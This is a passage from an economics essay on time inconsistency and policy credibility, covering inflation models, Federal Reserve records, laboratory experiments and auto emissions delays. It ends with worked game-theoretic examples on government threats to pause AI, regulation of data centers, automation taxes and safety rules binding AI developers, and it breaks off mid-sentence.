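In *Rational Expectations and Policy Credibility Following a Change in Regime* (Backus and Driffill, 1985), the government and the public are each unsure how the other will act, and both learn over time. Barro objects that a public made up of many independent people has no reason to act strategically, since none of them can affect the outcome alone. A single trade union bargaining over wages for the whole country might have such a reason.

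An untrustworthy policymaker may be unable to hide. The economist John Vickers found a separating equilibrium, in which the two kinds of policymaker behave differently from the start, so people can tell them apart. *Macroeconomic Policy Games with Incomplete Information* reconciles this with the pooling, in which both kinds behave alike, found by Barro and by Backus and Driffill. It also allows for random shocks that prevent the public from observing policy exactly, and for a broader range of doubts about the government's preferences. Such doubts still lead to low or zero inflation.

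Under rational expectations, then, a believed promise can be broken only if people are unsure about the policymaker's preferences or ability to bind itself. Doubt about future circumstances is not enough. In another version of their model, Barro and Gordon let the benefit of a surprise vary from period to period, so inflation is often higher or lower than people expected. But the bank is following a conditional rule in that version, so it has not broken a promise.

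Barro's theory assumes that some policymakers can commit themselves and others cannot. He considered this reliance on different kinds of policymaker a shortcoming, and would have preferred to explain inflation by the institutions in which policymakers work. In his theory, a long record of kept promises could come from a committed policymaker or from an uncommitted one who has not yet chosen to break a promise, so an outside observer cannot be sure which kind they are seeing.

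### Plans for every possible past

Barro and Gordon assumed how people would react to a broken promise. Chari and Kehoe's *Sustainable Plans* (1990) gave a general definition of the promises a government can keep when it cannot bind itself. A sustainable plan specifies what the government and the public will do after every possible history of past policies, including those in which the government broke its promises. After each history, neither the government nor any private person can have a reason to depart from the plan.

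They applied the definition to the capital tax. In the earlier example, a government that had promised a 20 percent tax was tempted to seize all 125 units of each household's savings. Suppose it faces the same choice every year, its discount factor is 0.9, and each unit it raises by taxing labor wastes another 0.3 units by discouraging work. Seizing the savings lets it raise 100 fewer units from labor, which avoids 30 units of waste.

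If households respond by saving nothing the next year, each one loses the 25 units its savings would have earned. The government must also raise 25 more from labor, which wastes another 7.5. The total loss of 32.5 is worth 29.25 today, just less than the 30 gained by breaking the promise, so one year without saving would not deter the government. Two years easily would. The promise to tax capital at 20 percent is then sustainable, although the government remains free to break it at any time.

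Chari explains that this solution is fragile because it requires a future with no known last period, as in the inflation model, and beliefs that change abruptly, so that even a small departure from the promised policy can make people give up on it altogether. If a government adjusts its policy for a good reason, people may take the adjustment as a sign that the old promises no longer hold. Economists cannot estimate this danger from past data, because the departure never happens while the plan works, so nobody sees how people would react. Chari suggests that governments should change policy only after extensive public debate, which would let people understand the change and let officials learn what people expect.

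### Promises that people can check

People can withdraw their trust from a government that breaks its word only if they can tell it has done so. Building on work by the economists Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe, Stokey explores this with a central bank that must choose between promising a certain growth rate for the money supply and promising a particular exchange rate.

In her model people cannot observe money growth. They see only inflation, which also depends on shocks outside the bank's control, so they stop trusting the bank whenever inflation rises above some threshold. A bank that has kept its promise exactly will therefore sometimes lose its reputation through bad luck. People have to withdraw their trust even if they feel sure the bank kept its promise, because a bank that could count on being excused would start to inflate.

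An exchange rate is public, so everyone notices immediately if the bank departs from its promise, and the bank never loses trust by accident. But a fixed exchange rate also brings in the swings in foreign inflation. A bank that could bind itself would choose whichever policy kept inflation steadier, regardless of visibility. A bank that relies on its reputation may do better with the exchange rate, even if inflation varies somewhat more.

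Stokey also asks how long people should withhold their trust after inflation crosses the threshold. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, the best arrangement is for trust never to return. The harsher penalty allows people to set a higher threshold, which reduces the number of accidental crossings. She doubts this would happen in practice, since a country would presumably soon replace the head of the bank or the bank itself.

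In her second model, chance decides each period whether a farsighted or a myopic government is in office, and the myopic one considers only the present. Government spending is high in half the periods and zero in the rest. When it is high, the myopic government pays for it entirely with a tax that takes two-thirds of what households have invested. Since investments return only 20 percent, nobody would invest if such a government were always in power. To offset the effect of this tax, the farsighted government must tax investment less, or even subsidize it, and tax labor more to pay for this.

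Stokey compares discretion backed by reputation with a simple rule that caps the tax on investment at 40 percent. The rule is crude, and it would do slightly worse than discretion if the government were certain to be farsighted. In her example, the rule does better once the chance of a myopic government exceeds about 40 percent. The cap gives households enough reason to invest whoever is in power, which provides most of the benefit of perfect commitment.

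The cap works only because Stokey assumes that the myopic government cannot repeal it. She argues for rules that are hard to change, but a society can adopt such a rule only while a willing government is in office. The alternative is to rely on reputation. Her models show how a reputation can discipline a government that already has one, but she concludes that economic theory has little to offer on how a government acquires it. She suggests that part of the answer may be that some central bankers can persuade people both that the bank will keep its word and that everyone else believes it will.

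## Does the argument hold up in inflation, laboratory and pollution evidence?

Inflation provides the longest test of the expectations account, because central banks make the same decision repeatedly and governments record the results. American inflation rose from little more than 1 percent a year in the early 1960s to about 9 percent in the mid-1970s and again around 1980, before falling. Barro and Gordon's model explains why inflation can be too high, but it predicts equally high inflation every year if the central bank's aims and circumstances never change. The model can therefore explain the rise and fall only if those aims or circumstances changed.

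### Forty years of American inflation

Ireland (1998), in *Does the Time-Consistency Problem Explain the Behavior of Inflation*, looked for the moving part in the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that prevails when inflation is what people expected. He assumed that the central bank wants to hold unemployment at some fixed fraction of the natural rate. If the fraction is three-quarters, a natural rate of 4 percent leaves the bank wishing for one point less unemployment, and a natural rate of 8 percent leaves it wishing for two points less. The more it wishes for, the stronger its temptation to create surprise inflation, and the higher the inflation that results:

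π = s(1 − k)/w × Uⁿ

Here Uⁿ is the natural rate the bank expects, *k* is the fraction of that rate it aims for, *s* is the fall in unemployment from one point of surprise inflation, and *w* is the weight the bank gives to inflation relative to unemployment.

If this is right, inflation and unemployment should drift up and down together over the decades. Ireland tested this prediction on quarterly American data from 1960 to mid-1997. Unemployment wandered without returning to a fixed average, and inflation probably did too. Under the theory, each can wander, but a weighted difference between them must stay stable, a relationship statisticians call cointegration. Two tests rejected the absence of cointegration at the 5 percent level or better, both for the full period and for the data from 1970 onward. Nonejad, in *Reproducing the results in "Does the time-consistency problem explain the behavior..."*,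 later obtained the same central results by Bayesian methods.

The model did much worse at explaining changes from one quarter to the next. It places ten restrictions on how inflation and unemployment can move in the short run, and Ireland's test of them produced a statistic of 275. If the restrictions were true, a figure above 29.6 would have had less than one chance in a thousand of arising. The model treats any gap between actual inflation and the level that unemployment implies as a random error that disappears by the next quarter, but in the data nearly nine-tenths of the gap remained. Ireland thought it unreasonable to expect three simple equations to capture such detail, and was more impressed that they got the long run right.

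Even in the long run, the estimated effect is small. On Ireland's figures, a one-point rise in the natural rate adds about 0.17 points to quarterly inflation, or roughly 0.7 points to annual inflation. *Did Time Inconsistency Contribute to the Great Inflation?* (Chappell and McGregor 2003) cites Robert Gordon's estimate that the natural rate rose from 4.7 to 5.4 percent between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s. That would have added about half a point to annual inflation, which rose by several points. Even a three-point increase in the natural rate would account for only about two points of inflation. The theory correctly predicts that inflation would rise, but it does not explain most of the increase.

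The argument also has difficulty explaining inflation in other countries. As in the United States, inflation in many rich OECD economies was low in the 1960s, high in the 1970s and low again later, so ideally one explanation would cover them all. *Testing Commitment Models of Monetary Policy* applied Ireland's approach to these economies and found that it fitted only the American data. Doyle and Lam, in *Is the New Keynesian Explanation of the Great Dis-Inflation Consistent*, point out that all the major competing theories are broadly consistent with the American record, so researchers who rely on it end up arguing about which theory sounds more plausible.

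One of those rival explanations is ignorance. The economists Bradford DeLong and John Taylor, whose view Ireland discusses, held that policymakers in the 1960s believed higher inflation could permanently lower unemployment, tried it, and learned that it could not. If they are right, the mistake is unlikely to recur. Ireland drew a gloomier conclusion from his own results. If changes in the natural rate of unemployment drove inflation both up and down, the fall in inflation after 1980 was good luck, and high inflation would return with bad luck unless the central bank found a way to commit itself.

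### Did anyone try to surprise the public?

Blinder, who was vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, from 1994 to 1996, raises a different objection. In 1997 he argued that the whole literature on time inconsistency was largely irrelevant to modern central banks, because officials who know that they cannot hold unemployment below its natural rate will not try. In a later lecture, *What does Jerome Powell know that William McChesney Martin didn’t* (Blinder, 2019), he says that nobody told him of any policy rule while he was vice chairman. He adds that around 1980, just as economists were recommending rules, Paul Volcker at the Federal Reserve and Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain brought inflation down painfully without them, through "tough-minded discretionary applications of tight money."

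Blinder's own account of Volcker complicates this. From 1979 to 1982 the Federal Reserve said it was controlling the growth of the money supply and would let interest rates go wherever they had to. Volcker wrote in his memoirs that this gave the Fed a discipline it had lacked, and compared it to being lashed to the mast. Blinder accepts that this was a commitment device, if an unusual one. But Volcker was legally free to drop the policy, and in the summer of 1982 he did, with inflation falling and his reputation intact. Until then he had kept to it even though it was painful.

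McCallum (2004), in *The 2004 Nobel Prize in Economics*, finds such cases unsurprising. He argues that people watch a policymaker, and if it keeps behaving as if it were following a rule, they come to believe it. Some economists argue that a policymaker who cannot bind itself must end up with the bad outcome, because nobody would believe anything better. In McCallum's view, they assume that people form correct expectations on the first day of a new policy. *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* likewise denies that a central bank that cannot commit itself must produce too much inflation. But the economy can suffer before people are convinced. McCallum notes that most monetary economists blame the recession of 1981–83 on the tight money that ended high inflation.

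The reply to Blinder is based on the harm that lowering inflation would do. In Barro and Gordon's model, a central bank whose public already expects 4 percent inflation delivers 4 percent because anything lower would cause a recession. It has no need to deceive anyone. Chappell and McGregor report that the economists Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini therefore concluded that the critics were looking for the wrong thing. Under the theory, officials caught in high inflation would dislike it but think that now was a bad time to end it, and they would not be planning surprises.

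Chappell and McGregor found much of this in the records of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets monetary policy for the Federal Reserve, from 1970 to 1978, when Arthur Burns was chairman. They used detailed summaries of its deliberations and, for the last two years, transcripts from Burns's papers. In November 1970 one governor said that the unemployment needed to slow price increases would be unacceptable to the country. The following June, Burns opposed raising a key interest rate while unemployment was so high, because of how Congress and the administration would react. In 1978 another governor spoke of a "built-in inflation rate" that labor contracts had already fixed for the period ahead. Members treated expected inflation as given when they met, as Barro and Gordon assumed, even though they knew that their decisions contributed to it over time.

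The records also contain an episode closer to the surprise that Blinder denied. In October 1974, the committee wanted to ease policy as the economy slid into recession, and several members wanted to do so without drawing attention. One argued against any "overt actions." Another hoped that the bank would not appear to have given up fighting inflation. Chappell and McGregor allow that these members may only have feared that financial markets would overreact. But they also take the discussion as evidence that the committee knew a stimulus works better when people do not expect it to raise inflation.

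By 1978 Lawrence Roos, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, was comparing the committee to an alcoholic who will reform later but has a little drink at every meeting. He complained that it had set ranges for money growth "until we're blue in the face" and had done nothing about the excess. In the Burns records, these ranges come closest to a promise that the central bank repeatedly broke. Roos's comparison closely matches the textbook description of present bias, but the same minutes can also support time inconsistency without it. Under both explanations, the policymaker favors restraint in general but finds it too painful today.

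Chappell and McGregor admit that quoting from meetings cannot test one theory against another and that they had to be selective. They began collecting the passages while reading the records for a different project. The committee also did not share the theory's view of the public. Most members thought that expectations changed slowly, out of habit, and gave little weight to the idea of rational expectations. Chappell and McGregor reply that slow-moving expectations also settle at the inflation that the bank keeps producing, so the same problem arises even if the public learns only from experience.

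Simple error is a strong alternative explanation for the inflation of the 1970s. The economist Thomas Mayer found that Burns's committee consistently predicted too little inflation and too much unemployment, and Athanasios Orphanides traced its policy to a wrong estimate of the natural rate. A central bank that misread the economy would have inflated too much even without any temptation to do so. Chappell and McGregor reply that experience would have exposed such mistakes, yet the committee kept interest rates low year after year while inflation stayed high. Their reply is reasonable for the late 1970s but weaker for the first few years. Stokey, who takes time inconsistency seriously as theory, suspects that incompetence and pressure from interest groups cause many of the biggest policy blunders, and lists the inflation of the 1970s as a possible example.

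Former officials also disagree about whether the temptation is real. Plosser (2016), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, treats it as real in *Commitment, Rules, and Discretion*. He recalls colleagues who prized what they called "optionality" and tried to guide expectations about future policy while keeping complete freedom to change it. He thinks this made the guidance confusing. His complaint does not show that anyone planned a surprise, and Blinder could accept most of it. But it does show that some policymakers wanted the benefits of being believed without giving up the freedom to reconsider.

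### Policymakers in the laboratory

Researchers can't observe the same central bank both with and without the power to bind itself, but they can run an experiment in which some participants fix their policy in advance and others choose it later. In *Commitment versus Discretion in the Peasant-Dictator Game* (1995), John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Mary Walters had one participant, the peasant, decide how much of a stock of beans to plant. Planted beans multiplied, and a second participant, the dictator, taxed the harvest. The dictator set the tax before the peasant planted in one treatment and afterward in the other.

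The game is a version of the capital tax problem with a selfish government. As the theory predicts, peasants invested more when the dictator could commit. This confirms the first half of Kydland and Prescott's argument, that people invest less when someone can seize the proceeds later. The experiment does not test their more surprising claim, that the same thing happens when the government wants what the public wants, because the dictator and the peasant each want a larger share of the same harvest.

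*Laboratory Experiments with an Expectational Phillips Curve* (2003), by Jasmina Arifovic and Thomas Sargent, tested a setting closer to monetary policy. One participant acted as policymaker and set inflation, with some random error, while several others tried to forecast it. The policymaker earned more when inflation and unemployment were low, and could briefly lower unemployment by pushing inflation above the forecasts. Nobody could make a binding promise. Even so, in most groups the policymaker brought inflation down to near the level that a policymaker able to commit fully would have chosen. In some of these groups inflation later rose back toward high levels, and in a few others it never came down.

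These results support McCallum over the most pessimistic reading of the theory. The forecasters learned gradually from what they saw, and a patient policymaker could teach them to expect low inflation by delivering it. The occasional relapses suggest that the temptation remained.

John Duffy and Frank Heinemann reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Central Bank Reputation, Cheap Talk and Transparency as Substitutes for Commitment* (2021). Their participants also played Barro and Gordon's game repeatedly, but this time some central bankers could commit and others had only their reputations. Reputation was a poor substitute for commitment. To help the uncommitted bankers, Duffy and Heinemann let them announce their intentions in some sessions without being bound by them, which game theorists call cheap talk. In others, the public could see more of what the bank was doing, or a committee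 made the decision. These changes had at most a small or temporary effect on how well the group did.

In the experiment, central banks that had committed themselves also cushioned the economy against shocks, such as a sudden rise in costs, better than banks that had kept their freedom. Few advocates of discretion would have predicted this, since their usual argument is that a free central bank can respond to such shocks. But a committed bank could still follow a plan that set different responses to different shocks, and people trusted the plan.

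The two inflation experiments give conflicting results on how much reputation can achieve, and neither settles how a real central bank would behave over decades under a chairman who needs reappointment. For studying a rational promiser, though, laboratory evidence has one great advantage over the minutes of 1978. Participants in such experiments normally collect all their earnings at the end of the session, so a point won early reaches them no sooner than a point won late, and ordinary present bias should have almost no effect. When discretion still produces worse results than commitment, the main reason must be what the players expect of one another, or confusion about the game.

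### Firms that wait for the regulator to give way

A regulator often faces a handful of large companies that can each affect policy alone, unlike the millions of people a central bank deals with. *Markets and Regulatory Hold-Up Problems* (1999), by Hans Gersbach and Amihai Glazer, studies rules that can work only if firms invest before the rules take effect. Firms may engage in regulatory hold-up, leaving themselves unprepared because the regulator would lose too much by enforcing the rule on unprepared firms.

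Suppose a government announces a pollution limit for ten factories, to start in five years. Each factory needs equipment that costs 10 and takes years to install, and each clean factory is worth 20 to the public. If all ten install it, society gains 100. If none has installed it by the starting date, the government can close all ten, which prevents 200 in pollution damage but costs 300 in lost goods and jobs. It can also postpone the limit and be no worse off than before, so it postpones. The owners can foresee this when the limit is announced, so they don't install the equipment.

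If only one factory were unprepared, the other nine could replace most of its output. Closing it might cost society only 5 and would still remove pollution worth 20, so the government would enforce the limit and the owner would regret not having bought the equipment. Each owner therefore wants to prepare only if most of the others will. The best choice for each household on the flood plain also depended on what the others did. In an industry with three big producers, however, a single one may be too important to close, in which case it does not need to guess what the others will do.

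Gersbach and Glazer showed that tradable pollution permits can get firms to invest in cleaning up when they would otherwise hold back. A firm that cleans up early can sell permits to firms that did not, so it gains from investing even if others don't.

American car makers in the 1970s are the best-known historical case. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required a 90 percent cut in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions in 1975 models, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides in 1976 models. Congress chose limits that no manufacturer yet knew how to meet in mass production, to force them to find out how. The law allowed fines of up to $10,000 for each car sold in violation.

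| Pollutant | Model year set in 1970 | Model year after the delays | Final limit compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 1975 | 1980 | Same |
| Carbon monoxide | 1975 | 1981 | Same |
| Nitrogen oxides | 1976 | 1981 | 1.0 gram per mile instead of 0.4 |

The delays came one at a time. In 1972 the manufacturers asked for the single one-year extension the law allowed, and William Ruckelshaus, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, refused. In February 1973 a federal appeals court sent the decision back to him in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*. He then granted the extension and set weaker interim limits. Congress postponed the limits again in 1974, and the agency postponed them in 1975. Congress changed the law in August 1977, when manufacturers were about to build 1978 models that would have broken it.

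The appeals court said the regulator could in theory shut the industry down if the big three manufacturers could not comply, but would undoubtedly never do so because about one American job in seven depended on cars. The judges also worried that a late reprieve would penalize whichever company had done the most to comply. A manufacturer deciding in 1973 how much to spend on meeting the next round of limits could read in the published opinion that the heaviest penalty was not a serious threat.

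Dennis Yao modeled this contest in *Strategic Responses to Automobile Emissions Control* (1988). In his model, the industry knows more than the regulator about what it can achieve, and research sometimes fails even when a company tries hard. A regulator who sees no new technology therefore cannot tell whether the company was unable to develop it or chose not to. A capable industry may then hold back its research, since success would invite a strict limit and failure would make that limit look impossible.

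The same uncertainty makes the history hard to judge. Honda's new engine met the 1975 limits in government tests in 1972, which weakens the claim that nobody could meet them, but Honda made small cars and Detroit mostly made larger ones. The Justice Department had sued the American manufacturers in 1969 for conspiring to delay pollution equipment, and they settled without a trial. Still, most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust, so the threat produced a large investment even though Congress and the agency kept moving the deadlines.

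Some of the delays also had causes that nobody had foreseen in 1970. The 1974 delay followed the Arab oil embargo, which made fuel economy urgent, and the 1975 delay followed evidence that the new converters might emit sulfuric acid. Both look more like responses to new information than time inconsistency. The 1977 delay fits hold-up much better, because the regulators faced cars that were nearly ready to build and factories that would otherwise have had to stop. But a Congress that gave too much weight to immediate layoffs would have voted the same way. To attribute the delay to hold-up, one would need to show that the manufacturers had spent less on research because they expected Congress to give in.

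## How would the argument work for a promise to slow AI?

A government that threatened to pause AI would face much the same problem as Congress did with the car makers. It would want companies to prepare but would be reluctant to shut them down if they did not. An example with invented numbers shows when such a threat can work.

### A threat to pause

In the example, the government first announces that it will pause AI development unless the laboratories install certain safeguards. The laboratories then decide whether to install them. Finally, the government sees what they have done and decides whether to pause.

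| Outcome | Public's payoff | Laboratories' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards, no pause | 10 | 7 |
| No safeguards, pause | 2 | 1 |
| No safeguards, no pause | 4 | 10 |

The government cares only about the public. A pause would protect people from unsafe systems but also deprive them of AI's benefits. In this example, it leaves them slightly worse off than the risk does. The laboratories lose 3 if they install the safeguards and 9 if there is a pause. The table omits a pause after the laboratories have installed the safeguards, because the government has promised not to impose one and would gain nothing by it.

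If the government can bind itself, the laboratories get 7 if they install the safeguards and 1 if they don't. They therefore install them, the government has no need to pause, and the public gets 10.

If the government has discretion and finds no safeguards in place at the last step, it can get 2 for the public by pausing or 4 by doing nothing, so it does nothing. The laboratories expect this, so they are choosing between 7 with safeguards and 10 without. They don't install the safeguards, and the public gets 4.

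The government does not pause AI whether or not it can bind itself, so an observer who checked only for a pause could not tell the two cases apart. The safeguards differ, and that difference leaves the public 6 worse off.

This result doesn't depend on impatience, because the figures include every gain and loss in full, whenever it arrives. The government also learns nothing new after the announcement, since it knew beforehand that it would prefer 4 to 2.

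Now suppose that the public's payoff from a pause without safeguards is 5 instead of 2. The government would then pause if the laboratories did not install safeguards, because 5 is more than 4. The laboratories therefore install them, and the public gets 10 even though the government cannot bind itself. The pause still never happens, but the public's payoff has risen from 4 to 10. A government might make a pause less harmful by persuading other countries to pause at the same time, making sure that hospitals and banks can manage without the newest systems, or limiting the pause to the training of new models. The threat would also become credible if the government learned that AI without safeguards was more dangerous than it had thought, so that the public's payoff from allowing it fell from 4 to below 2.

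### Firms that half believe it

As in Barro's model of inflation, a promise can influence people and then fail if they are unsure what kind of government they face.

Suppose that each laboratory thinks there is a probability *p* that the government means what it says and will pause even at a cost to the public, perhaps because a law leaves it no choice. Suppose also that safeguards cost each laboratory a different amount, *k*, and that the government can pause one laboratory without pausing the others. A laboratory that installs safeguards gets 10 − *k* for certain. One that does not can expect, on average,

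p × 1 + (1 − p) × 10 = 10 − 9p

It therefore installs the safeguards if

k ≤ 9p

A laboratory whose safeguards cost 3, as in the first example, complies once it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the government is serious.

Suppose five laboratories have costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and *p* is 0.3. The cutoff is 2.7, so only the first two comply. The table shows the public's total payoff from all five.

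| What the government does | Laboratories with safeguards | Public's total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no promise | 0 | 20 |
| Makes the promise and keeps it | 2 | 26 |
| Makes the promise and abandons it | 2 | 32 |
| Makes a promise that everyone fully believes | 5 | 50 |

When the time comes, abandoning the promise leaves the public 6 better off than keeping it would. The public is also 12 better off than if the government had never made the promise, because two laboratories have safeguards that they would otherwise have left out. An abandoned promise may therefore have done some good, and even if some companies acted on it, that does not prove the government was sincere.

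This leaves the laboratories that believed the promise worse off. The laboratory with a cost of 2 ends up with 8, when it could have had 10 by doing nothing. It would have reason to demand that the government pause its less careful competitors. If the government refuses, all five laboratories learn that the government didn't mean what it said, and its next promise will have no effect on them.

A harsher threat is not always more effective. The 9 in the formula is what a laboratory loses in a pause, so doubling the length of the pause might raise the cutoff to 18*p*. But a longer pause would harm the public more, and the laboratories might find it harder to believe in. If that lowered *p* from 0.3 to 0.1, the cutoff would drop from 2.7 to 1.8, and only one laboratory would comply.

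### Whose choices a promise can change

In these examples, only the laboratories that the government is threatening act early. A real promise to slow AI, whether from a government or a company, influences the choices of more groups. The temptation to break it depends on how easily each group can reverse its choice.

A laboratory that promises to pause may hope that its rivals will adopt similar policies or train their next models more slowly. Rivals can rewrite a policy quickly and speed up again, although they cannot recover the months they gave up or the money they spent on safeguards. A laboratory that drops its promise should therefore expect its rivals to follow, which would undo most of what the promise had gained from them. This makes rivals a fairly weak source of time inconsistency, unless the race is so close that a few months decide it.

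Investors in data centers are more like the households on the flood plain. They build more if they don't expect a pause, which makes a pause more expensive because it would leave those buildings idle. The choice is hard to undo because a building and its power supply can last for decades. The owner may be able to switch the computers from training new models to running existing ones, but only if the pause allows it.

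Suppose a pause would spare the public 100 in expected harm and cost it 2 for every data center. Investors build 30 data centers if they expect a pause and 60 if they don't. With 30, the pause costs 60 and the government goes ahead. With 60, it costs 120 and the government calls it off. Investors turn out to be right in both cases. Even a government that cannot bind itself might then benefit from a clear announcement, if this led investors to expect the pause and build only 30.

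Businesses come to depend on AI gradually. A company may let experienced staff go, abandon its old software and redesign its work around an AI model. Reversing this could take years, because the people who knew the old methods have left. Each business is too small to affect policy, but together they can make a pause very expensive. A halt to training would only deprive them of the improvements they were counting on, whereas an order to withdraw models already in use would disrupt their work immediately. A government's promise to withdraw models is therefore more likely to become too costly to keep than a promise to halt training. A single AI company's promise has less influence on these businesses, since they can buy from another supplier.

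Researchers may join a laboratory because it has promised to stop if its models become dangerous. If it breaks that promise, they can resign, although they may lose expected pay or have to move. The laboratory then loses their future work but keeps the work they have already done. So the threat of resignations can hold a laboratory to its promise only while it still needs these researchers.

Legislators may take a company's promise as a sign that the industry is restraining itself and needs no law. If the company later drops its promise, they can still pass a law, but that may take years, and they cannot get the lost time back. Alternatively, they may turn the promise into a law that covers every company. Repealing a law is slow, so the company could then withdraw its promise and still benefit from the restrictions on its rivals, but it would gain little freedom because the law restricts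 it too.

### Strict rules after a promise of light ones

A government may also promise to regulate AI lightly to attract investment, then tighten the rules once the investment has arrived. Suppose a company is considering a data center that costs 100 to build. After running costs, the data center would earn 130 under light rules and 80 under strict rules. It is worth 30 to the public under light rules, and strict rules would add another 40 by preventing harm from the systems that run there.

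| Outcome | Company's gain | Public's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No data center | 0 | 0 |
| Data center, light rules | 30 | 30 |
| Data center, strict rules | −20 | 70 |

Once the data center exists, the government can raise the public's gain from 30 to 70 by tightening the rules. The company will not leave, because it has already spent the 100 and staying open still earns it 80. But a company that expects this will not build, and the public gets nothing. The best plan is to promise light rules and keep the promise, but the government will want to break it for the same reason it would want to seize savings in the capital tax example.

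Kydland and Prescott's argument therefore implies that governments can end up either too lenient or too strict with AI. A government that threatens companies to make them prepare will later be tempted to relax its policy, and one that reassures companies to make them invest will be tempted to tighten it. A data center can create both temptations. Once built, it makes a pause more expensive because it would stand idle, but it also makes a tax or a costly safety requirement easier to impose because its owner cannot move it. So a company that heard both a threat to pause AI and a promise of light regulation might reasonably doubt them.

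### Taxes on automation

Economists have studied whether governments should tax automation to slow it. In one model, the government would later want to slow it more than it had promised. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, divide workers into routine workers, whom robots can replace, and nonroutine workers, whom robots make more productive. People choose an occupation before they start work and cannot change it afterward. As robots become cheaper, the wage gap between the two groups widens.

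The government in this model wants to help routine workers, but it can see only how much people earn, not which kind of work they do or for how many hours. If it is too generous to people with low earnings, nonroutine workers can work fewer hours to earn the same amount and receive the same help. A tax on robots narrows the gap in hourly wages between the two groups. This makes cutting hours less attractive to nonroutine workers, so the government can be more generous, but the tax also makes production less efficient.

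In a model matched to the American economy, the best tax on robots is 7 percent in the first decade, 3 percent in the second and 1 percent in the third. It then falls to zero because the workers who chose their occupations before the policy began have retired. Helping these older workers cannot affect which occupations they chose. Younger workers still have to choose, and the government wants more of them to learn nonroutine skills, so it plans to treat future routine workers less generously.

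Guerreiro and colleagues state that this plan "requires commitment." Some younger people will choose routine work anyway, and they will then be as stuck in it as the older workers were. A government that reconsidered then would tax robots again to help them. But young people who expected this would have less reason to learn other skills. In this case, the government promises to stop slowing automation, and concern for workers who would otherwise fall behind tempts it to break the promise.

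*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) gives a different reason for a temporary tax. Workers replaced by machines may need years to find a new occupation and may be unable to borrow enough to get by in the meantime. Firms ignore this hardship when they decide how fast to automate. A tax can therefore make the economy more efficient, even if the government does not care about inequality.

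In Beraja and Zorzi's numerical model, the tax on investment in automation starts at about 5 percent, rises to about 6.5 percent over ten years and is close to zero by year 25. The tax lengthens the time automation takes to get halfway to its final level from 16 years to 22. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.8 percent more consumption, while other workers lose about 0.2 percent. Beraja and Zorzi note that their argument may be weaker for AI that processes language, because it tends to affect better-paid workers who can borrow more easily.

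Beraja and Zorzi model a government that chooses the whole path of taxes at the outset. They do not discuss whether it would later want to change that path. Their model has some of the ingredients of time inconsistency, because workers and firms respond to expected policy before it takes effect. Workers decide whether to change occupations based on the wages they expect, and firms have a reason to delay investment if they expect the tax to fall. Whether this would give the government a reason to abandon its plan is an open question.

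A promise to end the tax looks more credible in Beraja and Zorzi's model than in the robot tax model. In the theoretical version, new workers can choose any occupation, so wages eventually become equal and the government has no reason to intervene. The numerical version cannot confirm this, because it includes only policies that fade in the long run.

A planned end date also matters to workers who have not yet moved to other jobs. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, find that temporary taxes on new technologies can be worthwhile even if the technologies eventually make everyone better off. They also consider the case where such taxes weaken workers' incentive to move, which is a reason to phase the taxes out sooner. But if workers expect the government to extend the tax to protect anyone who has not moved, a short schedule will do little to hurry them.

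All these taxes are mild compared with a pause. They slow adoption by making machines a few percent more expensive, and the models include no danger that could justify stopping altogether.

### A rule that binds developers to each other

Companies, like governments, can be unable to bind themselves to one another, and a government's rule may solve this for them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two developers who work on the same product. A general developer builds an AI model and makes it safe to some level. A specialist then adapts the model for a particular use, such as medicine, and can make it safer still. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two developers share the revenue.

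In the simplest version, let *s*₀ be the level of safety when the general developer has finished and *s*₁ the level when the specialist has finished. With an equal split of the revenue and the simplest values for the costs, the general developer's profit is

½s₁ − s₀²

and the specialist's is

½s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)²

Each developer bears the full cost of its safety work but gets only half of the revenue the work brings in, so both do too little. Without regulation, each adds 0.25. Both would earn more if each added 0.5, but the specialist works second and would not keep to an agreement to do so.

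| Situation | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement or rule | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Agreement that the specialist breaks | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Minimum levels of 0.5 and 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose they agree to add 0.5 each and the general developer does its part. The specialist can then earn 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, compared with 0.25 if it adds the full 0.5. The general developer would be left with 0.125, less than it would have had without an agreement. It can foresee this, so it does not make the extra effort. The specialist's promise is time inconsistent in the same way as the government's threat to pause.

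A regulator can solve this by requiring a safety level of 0.5 from the general developer and 1 from the specialist. Both earn more than without regulation, and the product is twice as safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this simple kind, as long as both developers get some of the revenue, both benefit from some set of minimum levels slightly above what they would choose on their own. They call such a rule a "commitment device" and suggest that it may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

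A rule that binds only one developer can do harm. If the regulator requires a safety level of 0.49 from the specialist and nothing from the general developer, the general developer does no safety work and leaves the specialist to meet the requirement. The product's safety ends up at 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 it would have reached without the rule. The general developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's falls almost to zero.

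The laboratories in the pause example would have no reason to ask for such help. They get 10 if the government cannot bind itself and 7 if it can, so they would oppose a law that made the government's threat credible. The developers in Laufer and colleagues' model gain from a binding rule because each depends on the other's work. Laboratories that compete for the same customers are in a different position, which the model does not cover.

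The model also assumes that the regulator sets the minimum levels first and then enforces them with strict penalties. If the specialist stopped at 0.75 and the regulator would rather let the product go on sale than lose it, the specialist would have no reason to go further. The general developer would expect this too, and the rule would no longer protect its investment.

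## How does present bias differ, and what would tell the two apart?

Present bias can make a company put off a planned pause even if nobody else reacts to the plan. Economists usually model this bias by reducing the value of every future outcome by the same extra factor, on top of ordinary discounting.

### A pause that nobody else knows about

Let *u*₀ be what a decision-maker gains or loses now, *u*₁ what it gains or loses next period, and so on. Its value for the whole sequence is

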